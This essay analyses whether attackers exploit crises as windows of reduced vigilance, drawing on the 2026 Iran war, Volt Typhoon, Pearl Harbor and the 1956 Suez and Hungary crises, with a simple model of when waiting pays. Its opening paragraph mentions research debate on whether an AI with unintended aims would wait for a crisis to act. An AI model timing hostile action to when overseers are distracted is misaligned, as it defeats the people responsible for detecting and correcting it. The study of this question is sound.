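# Crises and emergencies as windows of reduced vigilance for hostile action

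## How an emergency can lower or raise vigilance

An attacker who could strike today might instead wait for an emergency. The attacker might be an army, a terrorist cell or hackers already inside a power company's network, and the emergency might be a war in another region, an earthquake or a pandemic. Waiting may help because the people who would otherwise stop the attack will be busy, but emergencies also put people on guard, and the chance to attack may disappear before one comes. Historians have debated the question for Suez and Hungary in 1956, and since 2019 AI researchers have debated whether an AI system with aims its developers did not intend would also wait for a crisis.

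Vigilance here means the chance that somebody notices a hostile act, understands it and responds in time. It can fail at any of those points. A bank's software may flag a strange transfer on Friday night, for example, but nobody reads the alert until Monday. A window of reduced vigilance is a period when that chance is lower than usual. The timing of a hostile act is opportunistic only if the attacker chose the moment because the defender was occupied. Governments plan for this. The 2026 US National Defense Strategy, as Lawfare reported, considers opponents acting in a coordinated or "opportunistic fashion across multiple theaters", which the Pentagon calls the simultaneity problem. *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the concern as mainly about China, Russia and North Korea.

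### What lowers vigilance and what raises it

Leaders can follow only a few problems closely at a time, and an emergency uses up most of that capacity. British policy on Iran suffered from a prolonged version of this problem. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees Britain's intelligence agencies, complained in its *Press Notice* (2025) on Iran that ministers had concentrated on crisis management, chiefly over the Iranian nuclear programme, "to the exclusion of other issues". It said constant "fire-fighting" had kept the government from really understanding the country. Meanwhile, Iran's intelligence services tried at least 15 times from the start of 2022 to kill or kidnap people living in Britain. The committee praised the police and MI5, the domestic security service, for their response to that threat. The focus on crises had therefore hurt the government's long-term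 understanding of Iran without preventing the police and MI5 from noticing the plots.

Emergencies also cause diversion, the transfer of staff, money or equipment from one threat to another. By the fourth week of the war that the United States launched against Iran in 2026, two Patriot air defence systems had gone from Germany to Turkey, according to Associated Press' *As the US shifts missiles towards Iran, officials raise concerns of gaps*. By August the Pentagon was moving ships as well as missiles out of Europe and Asia, according to Ynet's *Iran war drains US weapons stockpiles* (2026). A Patriot system tracks incoming missiles as well as shooting them down, so the transfer reduced Germany's ability to detect attacks as well as stop them, and increased Turkey's. A crisis can raise vigilance in one place by lowering it in another, so asking whether vigilance fell "in the crisis" is often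 too coarse.

An emergency generates many warnings, such as rumours, sensor alerts and worried phone calls. Somebody has to check each one, and a report of a real attack joins the same queue. The attack may also look like part of the emergency. An engineer who expects floodwater to knock out servers will probably blame the flood for a failed server.

An emergency can also raise vigilance. Governments declare formal alerts, which trigger standing orders to check identities, close airspace or keep aircraft ready. Employers cancel leave and put more people on duty, so an odd event at three in the morning reaches someone who is awake. People who expect an attack are also quicker to suspect one. These measures and suspicions help only against the threats they address, so extra nurses and firefighters do not protect a bank's network.

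Psychologists have tested how expectation affects people's searches for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag, among harmless objects. Making targets rare can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30 or 40%. To find out why, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity hardly changed people's ability to tell a target from clutter. The difference was 0.13 on a standardised scale, too small to distinguish from zero. But when targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, and this threshold shifted by 1.80 on the same scale, a very large effect.

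If that carries over from the laboratory to security services, an alert makes people report more real attacks and more imaginary ones, without making them any better at telling the two apart. It may not carry over, because a common target in these experiments appeared about half the time, a rate that no airport or air force faces. The smaller studies also gave the larger effects, which suggests that the pooled figure is too high. Still, the direction of the effect is consistent, and the additional false alarms can do harm. In a rescue mission, as *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* points out, mistaking a harmless object for an explosive diverts attention from the real explosive and delays the response to it. Similarly, a security service that is readier to suspect an attack has more reports to check, and a true warning can get lost among them.

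### Distraction, weakness and cover

An emergency can help an attacker through distraction, weakness or cover. Distraction lowers vigilance because people are attending to something else. Weakness and cover can help an attacker even when vigilance hasn't fallen. A weakened defender sees the attack, understands it and responds at once, but with too few resources. Cover means that an act draws less blame while other events dominate the news.

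In August 2026, Europe was vulnerable, but there was very little distraction from the Russian threat. Associated Press' *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe are ‘beyond critical’* (2026) cited a US defence official who said that American forces there could not stop a sustained ballistic missile attack, and a CSIS estimate that the Iran war had consumed roughly 1,500 of 2,330 US Patriot interceptors. A NATO spokesperson and the Pentagon both denied a critical shortage. Despite this disagreement, officials remained alert to Russia. They were tracking missile stocks, and the director of the CIA had reportedly just been to Moscow to warn against an attack.

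Weakness can also last much longer than distraction, which tends to end when the emergency does. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* describes a near- to medium-term risk to American readiness for a war with China. General Randy George, the ousted US Army chief of staff, expected the missile defense shortage to run into 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*. An attacker drawn by such a shortage doesn't need to strike during the emergency itself, and may have shortages of its own. Ed Arnold, an analyst at a London military think tank, told the Associated Press that Russia probably could not keep up an air assault on NATO while bombing Ukraine almost nightly.

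The clearest evidence on cover concerns Israeli military operations. In *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, Durante and Zhuravskaya (2018) compared daily records of attacks by both sides with evening news content on the main American television networks. They found that Israeli attacks were more likely when important, predictable events dominated the next day's US news. The pattern held for attacks that risked civilian casualties and that Israel could postpone with little disadvantage, as one would expect if the aim was to avoid bad coverage, and this makes coincidence hard to believe. But American viewers could not have stopped an air strike, and the people under attack may have been as watchful as ever. The finding is therefore good evidence of deliberate timing, but it does not show that vigilance was reduced.

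The discussion-paper version of *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?* reported that only foreseeable events drove the timing of attacks. That makes sense if an operation takes a day or more to prepare. An attacker can choose a public holiday or an election in advance and rehearse for it, although the defender also knows the date and can schedule extra staff. An earthquake gives neither side any warning, so only an attacker who is already prepared can use it. Small, predictable gaps in vigilance also occur regularly without any emergency. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory* notes that an intruder can act at any hour, while a security officer has to fit countermeasures around the working day.

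### When waiting pays

A little arithmetic shows how much has to go right for a patient attacker. Let V be what success is worth, C what failure costs, and p the chance that the defender stops the attack. Acting is then worth, on average,

(1 − p)V − pC.

Distraction and weakness both lower p, the chance that a hostile act fails. Cover leaves p unchanged but raises V, if V is the value of success minus any blame. If V and the loss from failure, C, are both 1 and p is 0.4 in normal times, acting is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If p falls to 0.2 in an emergency, acting is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, three times as much.

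The attacker cannot simply pocket the difference, because the chance to attack may vanish first. Someone patches the software flaw, or a member of the cell talks. Suppose that emergencies arrive at random at an average rate of c a year and that the attacker loses its chance at an average rate of h a year. In any short interval the odds of an emergency against a loss are c to h, so the emergency comes first with probability

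c / (c + h).

With c and h both at 1 a year, that probability is 0.5, so waiting is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, which is better than acting now. With h at 3, the probability drops to 0.25 and waiting is worth 0.15, so acting now is better. With these payoffs, the two options are equal when h is twice c. If the emergency puts defenders on alert and raises p to 0.5, acting during it is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so waiting for it is worth nothing, however secure the attacker's position.

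An attacker may not know which kind of emergency will occur. Suppose it considers the distracting kind (p = 0.2) and the alerting kind (p = 0.5) equally likely and cannot tell them apart when one occurs. Acting in an emergency is then worth 0.3 on average. With c and h at 1, waiting is worth 0.15, so the attacker does better to strike now. Even a moderate doubt about whether crises lower vigilance can therefore make striking now better than waiting.

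The calculations so far also overstate the value of waiting, because they treat losing the opportunity as harmless to the attacker. If the attacker loses it because the police find the bomb, and that is as bad for the attacker as a failed attack, the value of waiting with c and h at 1 falls from 0.3 to −0.2. Waiting for a known date is a much better prospect. With h at 3 a year, an attacker would be foolish to wait for an earthquake, but it has a 78% chance of keeping its opportunity for one month, so waiting for a holiday a month away on which p drops to 0.2 is worth about 0.47.

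Actual values of h vary widely. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a review of the break-ins the security company investigated in 2025, gives a median of 14 days between intrusion and discovery, up from 11. If defenders find intruders at a constant rate, h is about 18 a year, and waiting for a once-a-year emergency is worth 0.03. By contrast, the hackers known as Volt Typhoon, whom the US government ties to the Chinese state, had kept their access to some American networks for at least five years, according to the official advisory quoted in TechTarget's *CISA Volt Typhoon had access to some US targets for 5 years*. If five years were typical, h would be about 0.2 and waiting would be worth 0.5. It probably isn't typical, since these are the networks where access survived, but some attackers can clearly stay hidden long enough to wait for an emergency.

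CISA (2024), the American cybersecurity agency, and its partners judged that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt infrastructure "in the event of a major crisis or conflict with the United States". A power cut is worth more to China in a war than in peacetime, whether or not American officials are distracted. The crisis therefore raises V but need not change p.

The best-known models of timing concern when to risk a means of surprise, such as a double agent or a broken code, and when to save it for something bigger. The political scientist Robert Axelrod posed this question for governments in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979). He also warned the other side that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes get large. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, applied the idea to hacking. In their model, the attacker knows this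 year's stakes but only the odds for later years. It also knows its tool's Persistence, the probability that the tool will still work next year if unused, and its Stealth, the probability that the tool will still work after use.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the choice with a die, where each year's stakes are equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6, a gain next year counts for 90% of a gain now, and Stealth is half of Persistence. If Persistence is only 10%, the attacker does best to use the tool at once, however low the stakes. If the tool is certain to last while unused, the attacker should wait for a 4 or higher. Waiting helps most when Persistence is high (a low h, in the terms used above), Stealth is low, and rare events carry enormous stakes. There is no reason to wait if the stakes never vary, which they suggest may be roughly true for card thieves and some terrorists. This last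 result assumes that the target's vigilance stays constant. They say that Persistence and Stealth both depend on that vigilance, but only the stakes change from year to year in their model. A terrorist with constant stakes could still gain by waiting for a night when the guards are elsewhere.

An attack during an emergency is poor evidence by itself that the attacker exploited distraction. The attacker may have been drawn by the stakes, the cover or the defenders' depleted ammunition, or may have planned the date long before the emergency began. Calling it a case of exploited distraction requires showing three things: that vigilance at the place attacked was lower than in ordinary times, that the attacker chose the moment for that reason, and that the choice brought a better result than the same attacker could have expected on an ordinary day. A case can meet one of these conditions and fail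 the others. Orders, diaries and intercepted messages can settle the question of motive, but a coincidence of dates cannot. The third condition is the hardest to establish because it requires estimating the outcome of an attack that never took place, and because plotters who waited and lost their chance seldom leave any record.

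## Pearl Harbor and the study of missed signals, 1941 to 1962

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, on Oahu, Hawaii, and killed more than 2,300 American servicemen. The Army garrison had been on alert for ten days, but only against sabotage. According to HistoryNet, the congressional committee that investigated the attack asked how it could have happened "with the almost certain knowledge that war was at hand". Much of the later theory of surprise attack began as an answer to that question.

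### What the commanders expected

By late November 1941, talks between the United States and Japan had nearly collapsed. On 24 November the Navy Department in Washington told its Pacific commanders that Japan might make "a surprise aggressive movement in any direction", and named the Philippines and Guam as possible targets. Three days later it sent a "war warning" (U.S. Navy, *Alert Message from Chief of Naval Operations*, 1941), this time expecting a landing in the Philippines, on the Thai or Kra Peninsula, or possibly in Borneo. Japan did attack the Philippines and land troops in Thailand at the start of the war, but the warning did not name Hawaii as a possible target.

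On 27 November the Army sent its own warning to Lieutenant General Walter Short, its commander in Hawaii, that hostile action was "possible at any moment". It ordered him to carry out reconnaissance without alarming civilians or disclosing intent. Within half an hour he replied that he had alerted his command "to prevent sabotage". Officials in Washington stamped the reply "Noted" and raised no objection. Short took their silence as agreement, according to *Critical Period* (1944), the Army Pearl Harbor Board's record of its inquiry. The commanders in the Philippines, in Panama and on the West Coast had received similar warnings, and all reported stronger measures than his.

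In January 1941 the Secretary of the Navy ranked bombing as the greatest danger to the base, followed by torpedo aircraft and then sabotage. *The Pearl Harbor Attack*, the US Army's official history of the episode, links the approach of war to a shift in concern from a carrier raid to sabotage. From the summer, planners in Washington were busy sending heavy bombers to the Philippines, and Hawaii became a stop for planes on their way west. On the morning of 27 November, Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, asked his war plans officer what the chances were of a surprise raid on Oahu. The officer answered, "none". Army intelligence in Hawaii also thought a carrier attack very unlikely, because so much of the American fleet, the eventual target, was there.

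### Guarding against the wrong attack

Short could choose among three levels of alert. The first was against sabotage, the second added air and sea bombardment, and the third added invasion. He chose the first, partly because the other two would have interrupted training. Under it, ground crews parked aircraft close together so that a few guards could watch them all. They also boxed ammunition and stored it far from the guns. At Wheeler Field, the main fighter base, mechanics removed the machine-gun ammunition from the planes, then from its belts, and put it in one hangar, which the Japanese happened to hit. These details come from *Hawaiian Air Force*, part of an official account of the attack. The attack destroyed or seriously damaged more than two-thirds of Wheeler's planes. The Army's only effective resistance in the air came from Haleiwa, a small field where one squadron had gone for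 gunnery practice with its planes armed.

The political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph, quoted in Barnea (2025), defines a surprise attack as one that tries to give the enemy "a mistaken threat perception, leading to an improper deployment of its forces". The deployment in Hawaii fits this definition well, although much of the mistaken perception came from the Americans themselves.

The sabotage alert's effect on vigilance is hard to judge from the aircraft destroyed on the ground, because both main airfields usually parked their planes close together anyway. Short also had his new radar sets run from four to seven each morning, which earlier studies had identified as the most likely hours for a carrier strike. Oahu therefore had less ammunition at hand than on an ordinary Sunday but a better chance of detecting the attackers before they arrived. The sabotage alert looks disastrous mainly in comparison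 with the second alert, which would have armed the fighters and the anti-aircraft guns.

Preparation for war elsewhere did more to weaken the island's ability to detect an attack. Trained bomber crews were ferrying aircraft to the Philippines. Kimmel had about fifty long-range patrol planes but saved most of them for the campaign he expected to fight, since constant searching would have worn them out. The few on patrol that morning covered the south, where the nearest Japanese bases lay, but the attack came from the north. Even after the bombing began, the first Army reconnaissance plane to take off searched to the south.

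### Did the crisis give Japan its opening?

Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto had proposed the raid in January 1941. The naval staff approved it on 20 October and provisionally set the date on 7 November, twenty days before Short declared his alert. The carriers sailed in late November with orders to turn back if the diplomats reached agreement. Japan therefore cannot have picked the day because Hawaii was looking for saboteurs. Its planners did pick a Sunday, but they could have done that in a calm month too. They certainly wanted surprise, and Robert Hanyok, a former historian at the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes how they used radio silence, deceptive radio traffic and eavesdropping on the Americans to keep the approaching fleet hidden. But the raid is weak evidence of opportunistic timing, because the emergency was Japan's own quarrel with the United States and the raid opened a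 war that Japan had already planned.

Historians disagree about how much the surprise mattered. Japanese war games had suggested that the attackers might lose two carriers and a third of their planes. They lost no carriers and 29 planes, about 8% of those that took part. The Army's official history nevertheless concludes that even ample warning would have made little difference to American losses, because the attacking force was so strong. The U.S. Naval Institute's *how japanese did it* (2009) agrees that the Americans could probably not have changed the outcome much. *Hawaiian Air Force* concludes instead that the defenders had the means to stop the attack, or at least to inflict heavy losses on the attackers.

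The raid offers a rough test of how much surprise mattered, because the Japanese attacked in two waves and only the first met an unready defence. The first wave lost 9 of its 183 planes (5%) and did most of the damage to the ships. The second lost 20 of 170 (12%). The waves carried different mixes of aircraft, which makes the comparison less exact. Most American fighters had also been wrecked before the second wave arrived, so a defence that was ready from the start might have done even better. Surprise clearly saved Japanese aircraft, but it is less certain that it also caused the loss of the battleships.

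### Signals and noise

By 1962, one main school of thought held Short and Kimmel responsible for the disaster, and the other accused President Roosevelt. *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) offered an explanation that did not depend on incompetence or conspiracy. Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at the Californian research institute RAND, wanted to know how a government that could read Japan's secret diplomatic messages, and usually predicted its diplomatic moves, could have been so unprepared. The New York Review of Books credits her with being the first to apply information theory to intelligence at Pearl Harbor.

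Wohlstetter explained the failure to foresee the attack by distinguishing signals from noise. A signal is information that points to a real attack, while noise is information that looks similar but does not. She argued that the Americans had plenty of relevant information but far more that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere. Japanese troop movements, for instance, were consistent with an attack on either Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union. Reports were scattered among offices that did not share them fully, partly for fear of revealing that the codes were broken. The reports that mattered were easy to pick out after the attack, but before it each had several plausible meanings.

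The last hours before the raid show what she meant. Around a quarter to seven an American crew sank a midget submarine near the harbour entrance, and the Navy was still checking the report when the bombers arrived. At about the same time radar operators picked up two Japanese scout planes, which a naval officer took for an American patrol. Soon after seven the radar station at Opana detected the first wave some 130 miles away. An Army lieutenant knew American carriers were at sea and assumed the planes were theirs. Each harmless explanation was reasonable and would have been correct on most mornings.

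Later that day, the defenders made the opposite mistake and saw threats where there were none. Many reports of parachute landings and hostile ships came in from all over Oahu, and all were false. Naval gunners shot down at least five planes from the American carrier *Enterprise*. During the night, some Army patrols fired at each other.

Signal detection theory, which began with radar and the psychology of perception, sorts an observer's decisions into four outcomes: detecting a real attack (a hit), missing one, raising a false alarm, and correctly ignoring a harmless event. Better radar or codebreaking can increase hits without adding false alarms, but a lower threshold for acting increases both. The soldiers on Oahu had lowered their threshold, like the people in the search experiments of Caruso and colleagues. Too many false alarms can raise the threshold again, as Israel found before the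 1973 war.

### A worked example

How much should one sighting worry a commander? Let A be the chance of an attack on a given day before any sighting, H the share of attack days on which some indicator appears, and F the share of other days on which it appears. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of an attack after a sighting is

AH / (AH + (1 − A)F).

Suppose that attacks occur on 1 day in 1,000, and that the indicator appears on 90% of attack days and 5% of other days. In 100,000 days, it would appear on 90 of the 100 attack days and on 4,995 other days. The chance of an attack on a day when the indicator appears is therefore 1.8%. The indicator is fairly good, but most of its appearances are false alarms because attacks are so rare.

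If a crisis fills the air and sea with so much unusual traffic that the indicator appears on 30% of harmless days, the chance of attack after a sighting drops to 0.3%. But a crisis may also make an attack more likely. If A rises to 1 in 100, the chance of attack after a sighting is 2.9%, which is higher than in the quiet period despite the extra noise. A crisis can therefore make a sighting weaker evidence of an attack while raising the chance that an attack follows one. Because noise has increased sixfold, the initial odds of attack must also increase about sixfold for a sighting to indicate the same chance of attack as before.

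Whether 2.9% is enough to act on depends on how the losses from an alert compare with the losses it would prevent. If a day of full alert causes one unit of loss and would prevent fifty in an attack, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of attack exceeds 2%. The commander should then respond to a sighting in the crisis but not in the quiet period, and should expect about 33 false alerts for every real attack the indicator catches. Waiting for more evidence is another option. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises: Pearl Harbor Revisited* analyzes the choice between warning a leader now and waiting until the signals are clearer, when the delay may use up the time needed to respond.

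On Oahu, however, the real difficulty was the initial chance assigned to an attack. The messages of late November made war seem more likely, but they did not make Hawaii seem a more likely target than Manila. A decoded message showing that talks had failed would look the same whichever place Japan planned to attack first, so it could not help anyone choose between the two. If A, the initial chance, is zero, as Kimmel's war plans officer judged, the formula gives zero after any sighting. In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote of a "poverty of expectations", which describes this problem better than "noise" does.

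### Were the signals there?

Several later scholars doubted that noise was the main problem. In *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise* (1987), Ariel Levite compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when the Americans ambushed a Japanese fleet whose plans they had discovered. He argued that the Americans had no comparably reliable information about Japan's target before Pearl Harbor. On this view, what Wohlstetter took for signals were hints that looked meaningful only in hindsight, and analysts could not have used them.

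Evidence that Wohlstetter did not have in 1962 complicates both positions. *Pearl Harbor Revisited* (Parker, 2013), a history published by the NSA, examined Japanese naval messages that the US Navy intercepted between September and early December 1941 but did not translate until 1945. The messages showed that Japan had created a large carrier strike force with an objective somewhere in the Pacific far from Indochina and the Philippines. The codebreakers had too few staff and had concentrated on diplomatic traffic. The signals therefore existed, but analysts missed them because they could not read the messages, not because noise hid them.

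Frederick Parker thinks that the United States might have avoided the disaster if its codebreakers had worked on Japanese naval messages. That is possible, but the messages pointed to an objective far from the Philippines without naming a harbour, and a translator working in 1945 already knew what to look for. Commanders might also have ignored the decrypted messages. Parker writes that they already regarded what analysts inferred from the pattern of Japanese radio traffic as "more an elaborate rumor than trustworthy source material".

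That distrust is important to Erik Dahl's argument in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*. Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, argues that warnings prevent attacks when they are precise enough to act on and leaders are willing to listen. He rejects the idea that success comes from more imagination or from "connecting the dots". According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, he found both conditions at Midway and neither at Pearl Harbor. By the spring of 1942, Navy codebreakers under Joseph Rochefort could read parts of the main Japanese naval code, and Rochefort convinced Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, that the analysis was sound.

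Midway is a good comparison because the two navies were the same and only six months had passed. It cannot separate Dahl's two conditions, though, because codebreaking had improved and Nimitz also needed no persuading that Japanese carriers could strike a distant base. For the months before Pearl Harbor, the untranslated messages favour Levite and Dahl, since the most specific evidence never reached anyone who could use it. Wohlstetter's account fits the final morning better, because the submarine and radar contacts were specific and people noticed them in time to do at least something, but they got lost among ordinary events.

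Richard Betts, another political scientist, put more of the blame on leaders. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that the worst failures of warning come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. Short's testimony gives this some support. He agreed that the Army taught commanders to prepare for the worst an enemy could do, and his own air commander had helped write an estimate that described a surprise air attack. He prepared for sabotage because everything he heard from Washington, and everything he didn't hear, suggested that his superiors expected nothing worse.

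Betts doubted that reforms could cure the problem, since planning for the worst case and the other usual remedies are either impractical or create new difficulties. One such remedy is for analysts to issue warnings with less certainty than they usually demand, which Ephraim Kam favored, according to a review of his book *Surprise Attack* in Conflict Quarterly. In Hawaii, responding to more warnings would have been hard to sustain. The air commanders' estimate called for searches in every direction out to at least a thousand miles, but they knew their planes could not keep this up for long, so they recommended starting only when war was imminent. Someone still had to decide when that was, and although Washington had come close to telling them by 27 November, Kimmel kept most of his patrol planes on the ground.

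## Suez and Hungary in 1956

In the autumn of 1956 the Soviet Union crushed a revolution in Hungary while Britain, France and Israel were at war with Egypt over the Suez Canal. Many people immediately connected the two events. Gusztáv Kecskés (2016) recounts in *Az „ikerválság”* ("The Twin Crisis") that hundreds of students in Hamburg marched with signs calling the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, the murderer of Budapest. Most Canadians and West Germans thought that Moscow would never have acted so brutally if Suez had not drawn attention away. Others suspected that Britain, France and Israel had exploited Moscow's trouble in Hungary to attack Egypt. Unlike Japan, which had created the crisis that preceded Pearl Harbor, each attacker in 1956 could have taken advantage of an emergency that someone else had started.

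### From 23 October to 6 November

Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the canal company in July. From 22 to 24 October, British, French and Israeli leaders met secretly at Sèvres, near Paris, to settle their response. They agreed that Israel would attack Egypt on 29 October. Britain and France would then demand an end to the fighting and, when Egypt refused, as they expected, would occupy the canal zone on the pretext of protecting shipping.

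On 23 October, during the Sèvres talks, several hundred thousand people gathered in Budapest, and many called for independence and democracy. State security troops fired on unarmed demonstrators outside the main radio station, and a rebellion broke out. Soviet forces entered the city early the next morning. Moscow sent about 31,500 troops and 1,130 tanks and self-propelled guns to Budapest, other cities and the Austrian border. The armour had too little infantry to protect it in the streets. Young people attacked it with grenades and petrol bombs, and the fighting spread. On 28 October the new prime minister, the reform communist Imre Nagy, accepted the uprising as a national and democratic movement, and a ceasefire began.

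Israel attacked on 29 October, as planned. On the 30th Britain and France issued their ultimatum. In Budapest that day Nagy restored a multi-party system, and a crowd stormed the Communist Party's city headquarters in Republic Square and killed disarmed security troops in revenge. On the 31st the Soviet leadership decided to invade Hungary, and British and French aircraft began bombing Egypt. Hungary declared itself neutral on 1 November and withdrew from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance.

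The Soviet invasion of Hungary began early on 4 November. British and French paratroops dropped on Port Said, at the northern end of the canal, on the 5th. More troops landed from the sea on the 6th, the day American voters re-elected President Dwight Eisenhower. American pressure forced Britain and France to stop fighting that day. In Hungary, the revolution was effectively over by the 8th. The fighting there killed or wounded roughly 22,000 Hungarians and nearly 2,300 Soviet soldiers, according to the historian Mark Kramer's essay in the Cold War International History Project's *New Evidence on 1953, 1956 Crises*.

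### What the Soviet leaders told each other

The Presidium, the Soviet Communist Party's highest body, kept no verbatim transcripts, but Vladimir Malin, the head of the party's General Department, took notes by hand. The Russian archives released his notes on the Hungarian crisis in 1995. *Working Notes from the Session of the CPSU CC Presidium* (Malin, 1956) is written in fragments and leaves out much of the reasoning. It is good evidence of what people argued but weaker evidence of what they kept to themselves.

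On 23 October everyone at the meeting except Anastas Mikoyan wanted to send troops into Budapest. Mikoyan thought that the Hungarians could restore order themselves and that Moscow should try political measures first. Five days later, before the war in Egypt had begun, the party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was already comparing the two crises and treating Suez as an example to avoid. He said that the English and French were "in a real mess in Egypt" and that the Soviet Union shouldn't get caught in the same company. Kramer takes this as a warning against a long, unresolved dispute like the one over the canal. Kecskés thinks that Khrushchev had probably learned of the planned attack from Soviet intelligence and was referring to the trouble it would cause.

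On 30 October the Presidium chose troop withdrawals and negotiations, which Khrushchev called the peaceful path. The defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, was ready to withdraw troops from Budapest and, if necessary, from the whole country. According to Malin's notes, he called it "a lesson for us in the military-political sphere". That day the Soviet government broadcast a declaration that admitted past mistakes, promised to respect its allies' sovereignty and offered to negotiate over its troops.

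The next day Khrushchev asked his colleagues to reverse the decision. He argued that leaving Hungary would encourage the Americans, the English and the French, who would see weakness and go on the offensive. "To Egypt they will then add Hungary", Malin recorded him as saying. Khrushchev added that the party would not accept a withdrawal. Maksim Saburov objected that the discussion was pointless after the previous day's session and that an invasion would vindicate NATO, but he eventually gave in. Mikoyan was still in Budapest. When he returned, he asked for another 10 to 15 days of negotiation and, according to Khrushchev's memoirs, threatened suicide. On 1 November his colleagues refused to reopen the matter.

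On 31 October, Khrushchev argued almost the opposite of the distraction theory, which holds that the West was too busy to respond. He said that the West was winning in Egypt and would soon turn to Hungary. According to Kramer, the Soviet leaders also assumed that Washington supported the attack on Egypt. In fact, the United States had proposed a UN Security Council resolution against it the day before. The split in the West cannot have been Khrushchev's reason for invading, because he had not yet recognised it.

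On 2 November, two days after the decision to intervene in Hungary, Khrushchev flew to Yugoslavia to win over its leader, Josip Broz Tito. The Yugoslav ambassador to Moscow, Veljko Mićunović, wrote in his diary that Khrushchev called the British and French pressure on Egypt a favourable circumstance for Soviet intervention. This is the best direct evidence for opportunistic timing, but Khrushchev was speaking after the decision and trying to persuade a doubtful neighbour. It shows that he expected the Suez war to help, and may show that the war made him more comfortable about going ahead.

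### Why the Presidium reversed itself

Khrushchev's fear of a second defeat explains fairly well why the reversal came within a single day, because the Anglo-French ultimatum had arrived in the meantime. Kramer says that news of British and French air raids was also reaching Moscow when the Presidium met. He dates the raids to early that morning, but military histories usually put the first bombs at dusk, and the RAF Museum's *World Aviation in 1956* gives only the date. If dusk is right, the Presidium was probably reacting to the ultimatum and the Israeli advance. Kecskés points out that Malin's notes contain no discussion of British and French forces entering the fighting.

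Nagy's wish to take Hungary out of the Warsaw Pact may also have contributed to the decision to invade. On 30 October he told Mikoyan and Mikhail Suslov, the Presidium's envoys in Budapest, that he wanted to leave, and they reported this to Moscow. Kramer thinks this was probably one of the reasons the Presidium changed its mind. Nagy announced the formal withdrawal only after the Presidium had decided to invade, so the announcement cannot have caused the decision.

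Newsreels of the violence in Republic Square were also showing in Moscow when the Presidium met on the 31st. Three Hungarian tanks sent to defend the building had gone over to the attackers, which suggested that the Hungarian army could not be relied on to put down the uprising. Mikoyan and Suslov had warned of this on the 30th.

Pressure from allies had been building for longer. Romania had sealed its border with Hungary on 24 October, and Czechoslovak commanders feared that the revolt would spread to Slovakia. Malin recorded the foreign minister, Dmitri Shepilov, warning on 1 November that without decisive action "things in Czechoslovakia will collapse". These fears help to explain why the Presidium would not give up Hungary, but they were nearly as strong on 30 October, when it voted for withdrawal.

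China's role is harder to date. Malin's notes for 30 October record that the Chinese leadership supported the declaration on troop withdrawal, but that later that day its envoy, Liu Shaoqi, said Soviet troops must stay in Hungary. Kramer believes that China changed its position only after Moscow did, because nearly all the other evidence suggests this. Khrushchev consulted most of his other allies after the decision to invade. Poland's new leader, Władysław Gomułka, objected to the use of force, but the invasion went ahead.

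Kramer concludes that the Presidium would "undoubtedly" have approved the invasion without Suez, but that Suez sped up the decision. He also takes the vote of 30 October seriously, and thinks the Soviet leaders may very briefly have been willing to let communism collapse in Hungary, 33 years before it did. These two views are hard to reconcile, because if the invasion was certain with or without Suez, there was no real chance that Moscow would let Hungary go.

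The Hungarian historian Csaba Békés argues in *Sixty Years On* that Soviet policy toward Hungary would have been similar without Suez, although the quarrel among the Western powers made things easier for Moscow. In his view, the Soviet Presidium would have withdrawn its troops only if Nagy kept Hungary communist and inside the Soviet bloc, and by then no Hungarian government could have done both. His strongest evidence is that Mikoyan, the most consistent opponent of force, told his colleagues on 1 November that they could not allow Hungary to leave their camp.

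Kecskés largely agrees. He accepts that Suez had a secondary influence, since it offered an excellent way to deflect the outrage that the invasion would cause. He also reports that two American historians disagreed about the connection. Daniel Calhoun thought that Britain's action made Khrushchev abandon compromise, while John Campbell thought that the two crises developed essentially independently.

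Békés explains better than Kramer what the Soviet leaders decided, because those who voted for withdrawal never said they would accept a Hungary outside the bloc. Kramer's narrower claim is about speed, and Suez may have brought the invasion forward by days, or by the two weeks that Mikoyan wanted. But it is hard to see what a delay would have changed unless the West was prepared to use it.

### Would Washington have acted?

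The United States had ruled out military help for Hungary before Israel attacked Egypt. In a speech in Dallas on 27 October, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said that his government did not regard the countries of Eastern Europe as potential military allies. The American ambassador in Moscow then pointed out the passage to the Soviet leaders. Kramer writes that Washington also forbade NATO forces to do anything that Moscow might find provocative. In his proposal of 31 October, Khrushchev predicted that there would be "no large-scale war". Malin gives no reason for that confidence, but the American message would have been a good reason for it.

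By 28 October Zhukov had sent four divisions from Ukraine into Hungary and was preparing to bring more from Romania. American intelligence detected all of this, according to *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back*, Maloney's (2026) study of both sides' nuclear forces during the crisis. The United States did not respond, which Békés attributes to the danger of a third world war and the division of Europe into spheres of influence. In his view, Suez was a "handy excuse" for a government that had spent years broadcasting promises of liberation to Eastern Europe and had no means of keeping them.

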